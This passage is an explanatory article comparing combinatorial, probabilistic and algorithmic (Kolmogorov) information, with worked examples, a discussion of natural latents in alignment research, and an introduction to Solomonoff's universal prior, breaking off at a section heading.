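# Combinatorial, probabilistic and algorithmic information in arguments about AI alignment

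## Three definitions of information

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures how much information a message, file or other object contains. Its usual unit is the bit, the amount needed to choose between two equally open possibilities. The American engineer Claude Shannon founded the field in 1948 with a theory based on probabilities, and most engineers still use "information" to mean Shannon's quantity. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov presented two other definitions alongside Shannon's in *Three approaches to the definition of the concept "quantity of information"*, a paper that appeared in English in 1968 as *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*. One definition uses only the number of possibilities, and the other uses the length of the shortest computer program that produces the object.

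The differences matter in work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. People in that field argue that training favours "simple" goals, or that human values take a great many bits to specify. What such a claim means, and sometimes whether it is true, depends on the definition used. Combinatorial information, the count of possibilities, is a property of a set. Shannon entropy is a property of a probability distribution, and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, is a property of a single object. Because all three are measured in bits, they are easy to confuse, though they differ as one person's height differs from the average height in a country, which are both measured in centimetres. Kolmogorov's paper has caused some of the confusion. In *Inspiring, Enigmatic, Incomplete*, an introduction to the paper for the Santa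 Fe Institute, DeDeo credits it with founding whole subfields and with "a thousand misconceptions".

### Counting possibilities

If a variable can take any value in a finite set of N members, naming its value conveys log₂ N bits, because that many yes-or-no answers, rounded up, are enough to identify it. *Algorithmic information theory* (Shen, 2014) gives the example of the Latin alphabet, where five bits are enough for each of the 26 letters because five bits have 32 combinations. Kolmogorov used the example of words made of k zeros and ones with a single 2 inserted anywhere. There are 2ᵏ(k + 1) such words, so each one conveys k + log₂(k + 1) bits, k for the binary digits and the rest for the position of the 2.

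Kolmogorov insisted that the combinatorial definition involves no probabilities. He thought counting suited questions about what a language permits, rather than what people write in it. M. Ratner and N. Svetlova had estimated how many grammatically correct Russian texts of a given length could be built from the words in a standard dictionary, which gave about 1.9 bits per character. Experiments in which people guess how a literary text continues gave considerably lower figures, as one would expect, since a literary text has to satisfy many requirements besides grammar.

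The definition has a conditional form, for what one variable reveals about another. Learning that x has the value a may rule out some values of y. If N(Y) values of y were possible before and N(Yₐ) remain afterwards, then log₂ N(Yₐ) bits are still open and x has conveyed the difference:

I(x : y) = log₂ N(Y) − log₂ N(Yₐ).

Let y be a string of 1,000 binary digits and x the number of ones in it. Before x is known, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 1,000 bits. If x is 100, the logarithm of the number of remaining strings is about 464, so learning x provides about 536 bits of information about y. If x is 0, only one string remains, and learning x provides all 1,000 bits. The amount depends on the value of x but is never negative, because learning x cannot add possible strings.

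Kolmogorov called log₂ N "entropy" as well, which invites confusion with Shannon's quantity. "Combinatorial information" is the safer name.

### Surprise and its average

Shannon's approach starts from a probability distribution. An outcome of probability p has a surprisal of log₂(1/p) bits: 1 bit for heads on a fair coin, 10 bits for an event with one chance in 1,024. Shannon entropy is the average surprisal over the whole distribution:

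H = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

When N outcomes are equally likely, each has a surprisal of log₂ N, so the entropy is also log₂ N, the same as the combinatorial measure. Any other distribution over the same N outcomes has lower entropy.

The surprisal of one outcome can be far from the average. MacKay (2003), in *The Source Coding Theorem*, prints fifteen strings of 100 binary digits from a source that emits a one with probability 10%. The entropy of the source for strings of that length is 46.9 bits, while the surprisals of the fifteen strings range from 37.3 to 65.9 bits. A string of 100 zeros, the most probable string, has a surprisal of only 15.2 bits, and a string of 100 ones has a surprisal of 332.1 bits. The entropy is the same whichever string comes out, because it is a property of the source.

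Because entropy is an average, a single observation can convey a negative amount of information, which Kolmogorov called a paradox. Suppose a bit has a 10% probability of being a one, so its entropy is 0.47 bits, and an observation moves that probability to 50%. The entropy rises to 1 bit, so by the same subtraction as before, the observation conveyed −0.53 bits. Only the average over all possible observations is guaranteed not to be negative.

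Entropy is useful to engineers because of its connection with codes. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each one ends without separators. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) gives the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 to the numbers 1 to 4. The message 0111100 can then only mean 1, 4, 2, 1. Short codewords limit the choice of others. Once 0 is taken, every other codeword has to start with 1. Kraft's inequality gives the exact limit: a prefix code with codewords of lengths l₁, l₂, … exists if and only if 2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … is at most 1. In the example, the terms are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1, so there is no room for another codeword.

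When a code's terms sum to 1, they form a probability distribution. A good code for a given source uses about log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome of probability p. Shannon proved that the best prefix code for a source with entropy H has an average length between H and H + 1 bits.

### The information in "War and Peace"

Kolmogorov accepted Shannon's definition for telegraph traffic. A post office that handles a steady flow of congratulatory telegrams can estimate probabilities from frequencies, calculate the entropy and choose its line capacity accordingly. But to measure the information in *War and Peace* this way, one has to place the novel in a set of "possible novels" and put a probability distribution on that set, or else treat its scenes as a random sequence whose parts become independent after a few pages. Kolmogorov doubted that either made sense, and he raised the same doubt about the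 hereditary information in an organism.

A source that emits either *War and Peace* or *Anna Karenina* has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however long the books are. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that this holds for any source with just two possible messages, however complex they are. Entropy is the right measure for designing a channel, since a receiver who already has both texts needs only one bit to know which to open, but it does not measure how much information either novel contains.

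Kolmogorov wanted to measure the information in an individual text, and also the information one text contains about another, as a novel does about its translation. His example was a map and the region of the earth's surface it shows, neither of which is drawn at random from a probability distribution. The map conveys a good deal about the region, although the microstructure of its paper and ink has nothing to do with the microstructure of the ground.

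### The shortest program

The length of an object's shortest description is a natural measure of the information in it, but only if "description" is defined precisely. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2018) shows why with a version of Berry's paradox. The paradox concerns the first binary string, in dictionary order, that no description of under 1,000 bits picks out uniquely. The English phrase that defines this string has 106 characters, or 742 bits at seven bits per character, so it is itself a description of under 1,000 bits that picks out the string, which contradicts the definition.

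Kolmogorov avoided this problem by allowing only computer programs as descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. The programs run on a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine, which can imitate any other computer when given a suitable program. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) notes that Ray Solomonoff, who was interested in prediction, had proposed using program length several years before Kolmogorov, though hardly anyone noticed until Kolmogorov cited him. Gregory Chaitin reached the idea independently soon afterwards.

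Algorithmic information also has a conditional form, K(y|x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x as input. The information x conveys about y is K(y) − K(y|x) bits. Kolmogorov's example was a long table of random decimal digits and a second table that lists the last digit of each one's square. A 0 or a 5 in the second table can come from only one digit, while a 1, 4, 6 or 9 can come from either of two. Eight digits in ten therefore leave one bit of uncertainty, an average of 0.8 bits per digit. A random decimal digit takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits to specify, so the second table conveys roughly 2.52 bits about each digit in the first.

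All of this seems to hang on the choice of reference machine. The invariance theorem, which Kolmogorov called his fundamental theorem, limits the damage: changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, and that constant is the same for every object. The proof is short. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, tell it with two programming languages, LISP and Java. Write a translator in LISP that accepts Java programs and runs them. Put it in front of the shortest Java program for x, and the combination is a LISP program for x. Hence

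K in LISP ≤ K in Java + the length of the translator.

The translator does not depend on x. A translator in the other direction gives the opposite inequality, so the two values differ by at most the length of the longer translator. The machine has to detect where the translator ends and the program begins, so the translator is written in a form that marks its own end, as prefix codes do. In Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff's version of the proof, this lengthens a translator of e bits to 2e + 1 bits.

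Kolmogorov guessed that the constant between "reasonable" machines would be in the hundreds of bits, not the tens of thousands. The computer scientist John Tromp has since built a reference machine that makes it possible to check. *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes a 232-bit universal machine in his language, and an 829-bit interpreter that lets a byte-based version of the language run programs written in an unrelated eight-instruction language. These sizes fit Kolmogorov's guess, but achieving them takes good design. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) compares Tromp's 210-bit interpreter with a universal Turing machine by Roger Penrose whose encoding takes 5,495 bits.

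A difference of a few hundred bits is negligible against the millions of bits in *War and Peace*. The novel has a few million characters. In tests at Moscow State University, people guessed how literary texts continued, and the results put the upper limit on information at between 0.9 and 1.4 bits per character for a reader who already knows the language and style. A few hundred bits matter a great deal for short strings, and Kolmogorov thought it meaningless to ask how much information 0110 conveys about 1100.

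No program can compute K, and the proof is a version of Berry's paradox. Suppose a 5,000-bit program could compute it. A larger program could then use it to go through all strings in order and output the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. The extra instructions might take a few hundred bits, and the number "one million" a few dozen more. The larger program would therefore be under 6,000 bits, but it would output a string that no program shorter than a million bits can produce, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a K-computing program of any length, provided the target number is large enough.

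Upper limits on K are easy to find, because the length of any program that outputs x is one. Someone could run all programs shorter than x in parallel and record the length of the shortest that has produced x so far. The record eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and no general method can determine whether it will halt. File compressors also give upper limits, though sometimes poor ones. For example, gzip compresses a file of 65,536 ones to 344 bits, while Tromp has a 55-bit program that outputs exactly that file. Lower limits are much harder to find. Kolmogorov proved that a computable function that stays below K wherever it gives an answer cannot grow without limit. A short program for a string therefore shows that the string is simple, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is complex.

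### Three strings of 1,000 bits

Take three strings of 1,000 binary digits. The first is all zeros, the second contains the first binary digits of π, and the third records 1,000 tosses of a fair coin.

Counting assigns 1,000 bits each to the string of zeros, the digits of π and the record of coin tosses if they are treated as members of the set of all 1,000-bit strings. The result depends on the set chosen. In the set of strings with exactly 100 ones, each member carries about 464 bits, but this set excludes the string of zeros and the digits of π, about half of which are ones, and almost certainly excludes the record of tosses. A set that contained only the digits of π would give them zero bits.

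In the probabilistic definition, the value depends instead on the choice of distribution. A fair source has an entropy of 1,000 bits for strings of this length, and all three strings have a surprisal of 1,000 bits. A source with 10% ones has an entropy of about 469 bits, and its closeness to 464 follows from a theorem connecting the two quantities. Under that source, the string of zeros has a surprisal of 152 bits, while the digits of π and the coin tosses, with ones in about half their places, have surprisals of around 1,700 bits each. The biased source therefore distinguishes the string of zeros from the other two, but it gives those two almost the same surprisal because only the number of ones matters when a source emits its digits independently.

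| String | Among all 1,000-bit strings, or from a fair source | Surprisal, source with 10% ones | Kolmogorov complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 zeros | 1,000 bits | 152 bits | a very short program, plus the number 1,000 |
| Opening digits of π | 1,000 bits | about 1,700 bits | a somewhat longer program, plus the number 1,000 |
| Fair coin tosses | 1,000 bits | about 1,700 bits | almost certainly close to 1,000 bits or above |

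Kolmogorov complexity does distinguish the digits of π from the coin tosses. A program for the zeros needs an instruction to print 0 a given number of times and the number 1,000, which takes fewer than 20 bits even in a form that marks its own end. The digits of π need a fixed program of a few lines and the same number. Fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs are shorter than 980 bits, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a complexity below 980 bits. A fair coin produces every string with the same probability, so the odds are more than a million to one that the record of tosses has a complexity of at least 980 bits.

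That count holds for any reference machine chosen before the tosses. Afterwards, one could always design a machine that prints this exact record in response to a single bit. The length of the shortest program also has an upper limit, because a program can simply copy out the string. On Tromp's machine, that takes 1,004 bits if the machine is given the program's endpoint in advance, and somewhat more if the program has to mark its own end.

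The gap in complexity between the zeros and π is a weaker result. Each complexity is a constant plus the bits needed to state the string's length, so the two grow at the same rate as the strings get longer, and only the constants differ. The zeros have the lower complexity on an ordinary machine, but they might not on a machine with π built in as a basic instruction. Grünwald and Vitányi call a bare statement that some string has complexity b "not very meaningful", because the theory is about how K grows with length. Their caution is partly justified at 1,000 bits, where an 829-bit interpreter would equal most of the difference in complexity between the simplest string and the most complex.

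### What K leaves out

Kolmogorov ended his paper by noting a defect in his definition of K, which ignores running time. A program counts as short even if it takes longer than the age of the universe to finish, and Kolmogorov remarked that short programs can produce some very simple objects only after computations of "thoroughly unreal duration". He planned to study a quantity Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x within a permitted difficulty t. If t is a number of steps, Kᵗ(x) never rises as t grows, and it eventually equals K(x).

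Semenov and colleagues show how large the gap can be. They take any time limit that a short program can compute, however large, and run every program of fewer than 1,000 bits up to that limit. They then choose the first 1,000-bit string that none of these programs has produced. Such a string must exist, because there are fewer of these programs than there are 1,000-bit strings. Its complexity is small, because this procedure is itself a short program for it. But no program shorter than 1,000 bits produces it within the time limit, so for anyone bound by that limit it might as well be a record of coin tosses.

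A less artificial example, from a 1979 paper by Leonard Adleman, is the largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1. This short description identifies the number completely, but finding its digits requires factoring, which took serious effort at the time. Computers now factor numbers of that size quickly, so the example would need a larger exponent today.

Kolmogorov never published the study he had promised. Semenov and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The first is that running times change with the model of computation and no model is the right one, so the choice of reference machine matters again, despite the invariance theorem. The second is that proofs about Kᵗ soon run into the unsolved question of whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

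## What each measure implies about the others

The set of 1,000-digit binary strings with exactly 100 ones has a combinatorial value of 464 bits, and a source that emits 10% ones has an entropy of 469 bits for strings of that length. The two numbers are close because the source gives every string with 100 ones the same probability, 2⁻⁴⁶⁹, and the combined probability of these strings is between 1/1,001 and 1. It is at least 1/1,001 because the number of ones can take 1,001 values, of which 100 is the most likely. There are therefore between 2⁴⁶⁹/1,001 and 2⁴⁶⁹ such strings, so the logarithm of their number is between 459 and 469.

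Similar theorems connect counts and entropies to Kolmogorov complexity. Each theorem has conditions, and an inference made without checking them can be wrong by any number of bits.

### Entropy and average program length

If a computer can calculate the probabilities in a distribution P, the average Kolmogorov complexity of the outcomes has limits on both sides, as Grünwald and Vitányi show:

H(P) ≤ average of K(x) ≤ H(P) + K(P) + c.

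Here K(P) is the length of the shortest program that calculates P(x) for any x, to any precision, and c is a constant that depends only on the reference machine.

The lower limit comes from Shannon's theorem on codes. Shortest programs form a prefix code, because each one marks its own end, and no prefix code has an average length below the entropy. For the upper limit, take a code that gives each outcome x a codeword of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. Anyone who can calculate P can reconstruct this code, so a program for P followed by the codeword for x is enough to produce x. Hence, for every outcome,

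K(x) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + K(P) + c,

and averaging both sides gives the upper limit.

The inequality for single outcomes means that a simply described source never emits an outcome whose complexity is much greater than its surprisal. An outcome's complexity can be much lower than its surprisal, as it would be if a fair coin produced the binary digits of π, but this seldom happens. If K(x) is at least k bits below the surprisal of x, then P(x) is at most 2⁻ᵏ × 2^(−K(x)). By Kraft's inequality, the terms 2^(−K(x)) add up to at most 1, so all such outcomes together have a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million for a gap of 20 bits.

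The gap between the average complexity and the entropy depends on K(P). For a million digits from the source with 10% ones, the entropy is about 469,000 bits. A program for P has to contain the 10% figure, the number of digits and some arithmetic. Even if that takes 1,000 bits, the average complexity is within about 0.2% of the entropy. For 1,000 digits, the same 1,000 bits would be more than twice the entropy, and the theorem would give only a loose bound. If the program for x receives P as an input, the K(P) term disappears and the average of K(x|P) equals the entropy up to a constant, even for distributions that no computer can calculate.

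### Typical outcomes and typical members

When a source emits its digits independently, the surprisal of a string is the sum of the surprisals of its digits, and chance variations in a long sum largely cancel out. If each digit has a 10% chance of being 1, each 1 adds 3.32 bits and each 0 adds 0.15 bits. About 95% of 1,000-digit strings then have between 81 and 119 1s, which puts their surprisal between 409 and 529 bits, within 13% of the entropy. The range is within 0.4% of the entropy for a million digits and within 40% for 100 digits, which is why the fifteen short strings that MacKay printed varied so much.

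The typical set is the set of strings whose surprisal is near the entropy. Each string with 81 to 119 ones has a probability of at least about 2⁻⁵²⁹, so there can be at most about 2⁵²⁹ of them among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length. The biased source nearly always produces one of these strings, but a fair coin almost never would. Whether a set is rare therefore depends on the measure, the weighting over possibilities used to judge it. The typical set leaves out the most probable string, 1,000 zeros, which has a surprisal of 152 bits. That string is vastly more probable than any one typical string, but there are so many typical strings that the source almost never emits it.

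Typical strings are usually also complex. Grünwald and Vitányi state that, for independent digits, the complexity of the first n digits is n times the entropy per digit, plus a remainder that becomes negligible relative to n as n grows.

Counting gives a version without probabilities. Suppose a short program lists a set S with N members. To specify a member, it is enough to give that program and the member's position in the list, so

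K(x) ≤ log₂ N + K(S) + c

for every x in S. In the other direction, fewer than 2ᵐ programs are shorter than m bits, so fewer than one member in 2ᵏ has a complexity more than k bits below log₂ N. For the strings with exactly 100 ones, all but one in a million have a complexity of at least 444 bits. The lower limit applies to most members and never to a particular one. Someone who has only been told that x belongs to S, and has no reason to think that x is special, can expect K(x) to be close to log₂ N. Someone who chose x because it has a pattern cannot.

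### Where the inferences fail

Low entropy does not make outcomes simple. Grünwald and Vitányi's counterexample is a distribution P that gives all its probability to one string x, chosen so that K(x) exceeds its length. The entropy is zero because the outcome is certain, but the average complexity of the outcomes is K(x), which can be arbitrarily large. The theorem still holds because K(P), which entropy does not measure, grows by the same amount. Anyone with a program for P can find x by checking strings until one has probability 1, so P is at least as complex as x, up to a constant.

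A distribution can have high entropy and still be simple. The uniform distribution over strings of 1,000 binary digits has the highest entropy possible for strings of that length, 1,000 bits, but a program for it needs little more than the number 1,000. Nearly all the strings it produces are far more complex than the distribution itself. Claims that a distribution is simple and that its outcomes are simple therefore need separate evidence.

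A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that is meant to look random despite its low complexity. If a generator turns 256 random bits into a million, it has at most 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, so the entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. The complexity K of any output is at most about 256 bits plus the length of the generator. Cryptographers nevertheless require that no fast test can tell the output from a million coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. This means no fast compressor can shrink the output noticeably, because such a compressor would serve as a test. An observer with unlimited time could find the pattern by trying every seed. No one has proved that any generator meets this standard, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP. Entropy and K both ignore computing time, so measuring how random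 the output looks to a fast observer requires a time-bounded measure.

The fourth failure is that a set's rarity does not determine its complexity. A random string of 1,000 binary digits has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of being all zeros, but the set containing only that string is among the simplest sets of such strings. A common set can also be complex. If we toss a coin for each of the 1,024 ten-digit binary strings and list the strings whose toss comes up heads, a random ten-digit string has about an even chance of being on the list, but describing the list almost certainly takes about 1,024 bits, one for each toss.

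When a rare set has a short description, its rarity makes its members simpler than a typical string. If S contains one in 2ʳ of the strings of n digits, then log₂ N is n − r, and by the inequality for members of a set, every member has a complexity of at most n − r + K(S) + c. For example, the strings with exactly 100 ones are compressible because they make up only about one in 2⁵³⁶ of all 1,000-digit strings.

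### Mutual information

Shannon's mutual information measures how much two random variables reveal about each other on average:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. It is zero exactly when the variables are independent. The algorithmic version has the same form but applies to two individual objects:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y).

The algorithmic mutual information between x and y equals K(y) − K(y|x*) up to a constant, where x* is the shortest program for x. Kolmogorov's original formula used x itself in place of x*. The two formulas differ slightly because x* also provides the value of K(x), which no general method can calculate from x. With x*, x conveys as much information about y as y does about x, up to a constant. Under Kolmogorov's formula, the two amounts can differ by something on the order of the logarithm of the complexities.

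This symmetry doesn't depend on how long the programs take to run. For example, one short program can multiply a pair of large random primes, and another can factor the product to recover them. The pair and the product therefore each convey nearly everything about the other, even though factoring can take far longer than multiplication.

The two kinds of mutual information agree on average when the joint distribution P of x and y is simple. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that the average algorithmic mutual information I(x:y) lies between I(X;Y) − K(P) and I(X;Y) + 2K(P), up to constants, where I(X;Y) is the Shannon mutual information. If the programs receive P as an input, the two agree up to a constant. But the Shannon mutual information can be zero even when two particular objects have a lot in common. Two copies of *War and Peace* have an algorithmic mutual information equal to the novel's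 complexity. If the distribution gives probability 1 to that text in both places, their Shannon mutual information is zero, because there is no uncertainty about either copy for the other to reduce.

If an inequality that adds and subtracts entropies holds for all random variables, it also holds for Kolmogorov complexities up to a logarithmic error, and vice versa. However, Lang, de Mulatier and colleagues (2026) remark in *Abstract Markov Random Fields* that the precise meaning of the higher-order terms, which involve more than two objects, is not yet clear for Kolmogorov complexity.

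### What processing can add

If Y is a satellite photograph of a region X, a filter T may make the photograph easier to read, but it cannot add information about the region. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(X;T(Y)) ≤ I(X;Y).

A fixed function can only rename or merge outcomes. Renaming leaves the mutual information unchanged, and merging cannot increase it.

That reasoning does not carry over to individual objects, where there are no probabilities to merge. Leonid Levin proved by other means that a similar law holds. In Grünwald and Vitányi's version, processing x with a program f and y with a program g gives

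I(f(x):g(y)) ≤ I(x:y) + K(f) + K(g) + c.

The extra terms are necessary. A "filter" could discard the photograph and print a detailed map that its programmer had stored in it. Its output would have a lot of algorithmic information about the region, all of it from the filter. It would have no Shannon information about the region, because the stored map is the same whichever region the distribution produces. The algorithmic law limits what a short program can add, while Shannon's inequality applies however long the program is.

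A randomised process can gain information by luck. A program that guesses a 20-bit password at random has about one chance in a million of gaining 20 bits of information about it. More generally, the probability that a randomised process raises the mutual information by d bits is on the order of 2⁻ᵈ. Levin used an extension of this result to strengthen Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which rules out any mechanical procedure for extending the standard axioms of arithmetic into a consistent theory that settles every arithmetical question. He showed that a procedure that also tosses coins has no appreciable chance of succeeding.

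### A case study: natural latents

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell apply mutual information to a problem in alignment. A person and an AI system might predict the same events using quite different internal concepts, and it would help to know when the concepts of one translate into those of the other. The paper considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable variables, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with latent variables, which are part of the agent's model but which the agent does not observe directly. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent Λ is a function of any latent Bob might use that accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

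She has that guarantee if and only if her latent meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once one knows Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is at least approximately an example. In a gas at equilibrium, one can estimate the temperature accurately from either of two well-separated portions. Given the temperature, the detailed state of one portion provides almost no further information about the other.

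Bob's latent has to carry all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Redundancy means that both variables contain Λ, so Bob's latent determines Λ. The conditions are also necessary. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. Alice's guarantee then requires Λ to be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so Λ has to be a function of X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition.

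If the theorem's conditions hold approximately, so does its conclusion. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records the median, which is the majority result. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which could easily land mostly heads or mostly tails. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

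Natural latents do not always exist. Take two bits that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that agree 90% of the time. Only a constant can be determined with certainty from either bit alone, and it leaves their 0.53 bits of mutual information unexplained. Using the first bit as the latent explains the dependence, but knowing the second bit still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to prove that if a latent meets a looser condition, which lets it include random noise of its own, then a latent of the strict kind also exists, even in the approximate case. They announced a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but later added a note to the forum version of *Natural Latents* saying that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open.

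Both conditions concern probability distributions, which limits what "translation" means. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post, defines "approximately determined" as having close to zero entropy once the other variable is known, and cautions that this may not imply other senses of the phrase. It does not imply a short translation. Bob's latent could be X₁ encoded with an enormous table of arbitrary symbols. Alice's latent would still be a function of his, but a program for that function might have to contain much of the table. Zero entropy does not imply a fast translation either, for the same reason that the seed of a pseudorandom generator can be hard to recover from its output. The theorem guarantees that the information in Alice's concept is present in Bob's latents, but not that Bob has a separate concept for it or that anyone could find it.

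The conditions can also be met trivially when there is only one known object. If the distribution gives probability 1 to a single pair of observations, the observations are independent and every entropy is zero. A constant is then a natural latent, however much they have in common.

A version for single objects would have to replace the independence condition with a requirement that the algorithmic mutual information between x₁ and x₂ be close to zero once Λ is known. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) had already made this substitution to infer causes from single observations. The single-object version would also have to replace the low-entropy condition with a requirement that a short program compute Λ from either object.

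*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, published online in July 2024, gives such a version. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised predictor that favours short programs. One such predictor, a customer, points at an unfamiliar drink and orders "one of those", and the question is why the bartender, another such predictor, understands which things count as the same drink. The post treats each drink as a string xᵢ, which a machine produces from a shared string Λ and a string φᵢ for the details of that drink. Mediation requires Λ and all the φᵢ to be nearly the shortest description of the whole collection. Redundancy requires Λ and a suitable φᵢ to be nearly the shortest description of each xᵢ alone. Λ must then contain any information that two drinks share, and it can contain only information that every drink has.

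If the customer finds one such string and the bartender another, a short program can compute either from the other. The program's length is of the order of the two approximation errors plus the logarithm of the complexity of the data. This translation is stronger than the one the probabilistic theorem provides because it limits the program's length, though not its running time. The result assumes that the two predictors divide the scene into the same drinks and use the same reference machine. A different machine adds the length of a translator to the errors, so the result is useful only for objects whose complexity is much greater than that length.

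A review posted under *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* points out that the piece has no rigorous example of an algorithmic natural latent. The reviewer tentatively suggests constructing one by choosing a complex program Λ, running it on long random strings φᵢ, and taking the outputs as the xᵢ. Carol can calculate her 0.058 bits with a few lines of code, but no general method can confirm that a candidate meets the algorithmic conditions, because no program can compute K.

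### Permitted and forbidden inferences

In the table, "simple" means having a short program, and the limits on K leave out constants that depend on the reference machine.

| What is known | What follows | What does not follow | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| P has low entropy | Average K is at most H(P) + K(P) | The outcomes are simple | All probability on one random string |
| P is simple | No outcome has K far above its surprisal | The outcomes are simple | Fair coin tosses |
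| x is in a simple set of N members | K(x) is at most about log₂ N, and most members are close to that | K(x) is close to log₂ N for this x | The string of zeros among all strings |
| A set is a tiny fraction of all strings | A uniform random draw will rarely hit it | The set is complex, or rare under another measure | The set containing only the string of zeros; the typical set of a biased source |
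| A set is a large fraction of all strings | A uniform random draw will often hit it | The set is simple | A list made by coin tosses |
| No fast test can tell a source from coin tosses | No fast compressor shrinks its output noticeably | Its entropy or the K of its output is high | A pseudorandom generator |
| I(X;Y) is zero | X and Y are independent | x and y have nothing in common | Two copies of a novel, with probability 1 on that text |
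| Alice's latent is natural for X₁ and X₂ | Any latent that explains their dependence determines hers | A short or fast program translates between them | A latent encoded with an arbitrary table |

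## Solomonoff's universal prior

Kolmogorov complexity measures complete objects, but predicting how a sequence continues from its beginning requires probabilities. In 1964 Solomonoff proposed weighting each possible continuation by the chance that a randomly chosen program produces it. This weighting is the universal prior, also called algorithmic probability. Its supporters regard it as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simple explanations.

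### Coin flips as programs

The construction uses a monotone machine, which reads its input from left to right and writes output as it goes. It cannot erase what it has written. It need not halt, so a finite program can print an endless sequence. A universal monotone machine can imitate any other monotone machine if its input begins with a description of that machine.

Let fair coin flips supply the input, one bit at a time. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string x. A particular 5-bit program comes up with probability 1/32, because five flips have to match it, and a program of length l comes up with probability 2^(−l). A program is minimal for x if no shorter beginning of it already makes the machine print x. No minimal program is the beginning of another, so the same flips can never contain two of them as their opening, and the probabilities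 add up:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

In *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity*, Hutter (2003) gives both definitions and notes that they are equivalent. The exponential weight on short programs therefore follows from the coin flips, without a separate penalty for length. Each extra bit requires one more flip to come out right, which halves the probability, so a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one.

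Conditioning on the data so far, x, gives the probability that the next digit is 1 as M(x1)/M(x). This eliminates programs whose output disagrees with the data and keeps the relative weights of the others. The probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1, because some programs print x and then run forever without printing more. Solomonoff also described a rescaled version in which the two probabilities add up to exactly 1.

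The coin flips can also simulate a random source. For example, the early flips may describe a source that emits 10% ones, and the later flips supply its randomness. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (Lang, 2025) shows that drawing a sequence from M is exactly the same as drawing a source first and then drawing the sequence from it. The probability of drawing a given source is the chance that the flips begin with some description of it.

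### The convergence bound

Suppose that the data come from a source μ whose probabilities a computer can calculate. A description of μ takes about K(μ) bits, so coin flips produce one with a probability of about 2^(−K(μ)). It follows that, for every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ) − c) × μ(x),

where c depends only on the reference machine. The universal prior can therefore never fall further behind the true source than a fixed factor.

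The effect is easiest to see when the source is deterministic. Suppose a 500-bit program prints the binary digits of π. Then M assigns every opening stretch of π a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, however long the stretch. Each time M gives the correct next digit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the stretch so far falls by at least half. Because that probability never drops below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, this can happen at most 500 times in the infinite sequence.

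For random sources, Solomonoff proved a bound on squared errors. At each step, take the difference between M's probability and the true probability for each of the two possible digits, square both differences and add them. The expected total over the infinite sequence is at most

ln 2 × K(μ) + a constant,

where ln 2 is about 0.69. If K(μ) is 100 bits, the total is at most about 69, leaving aside the constant. An error of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so M can be expected to make fewer than 7,000 errors of that size, ever.

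The theorem assumes that μ is computable and generates infinite sequences, but not that μ was drawn at random. It therefore holds even if an adversary chose a computable source to be as hard to predict as possible. The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur, which matters to the argument that the universal prior is malign. The bound also grows with K(μ), so if a source takes a trillion bits to describe, M could keep predicting it wrongly for longer than anyone will observe it.

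A related guarantee needs no assumption about the source. On every sequence, M's total surprisal exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant number of bits, which depends on the predictor but not on the data. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) derives this from the same inequality, with the predictor's probabilities in place of μ.

### The shortest program or all of them

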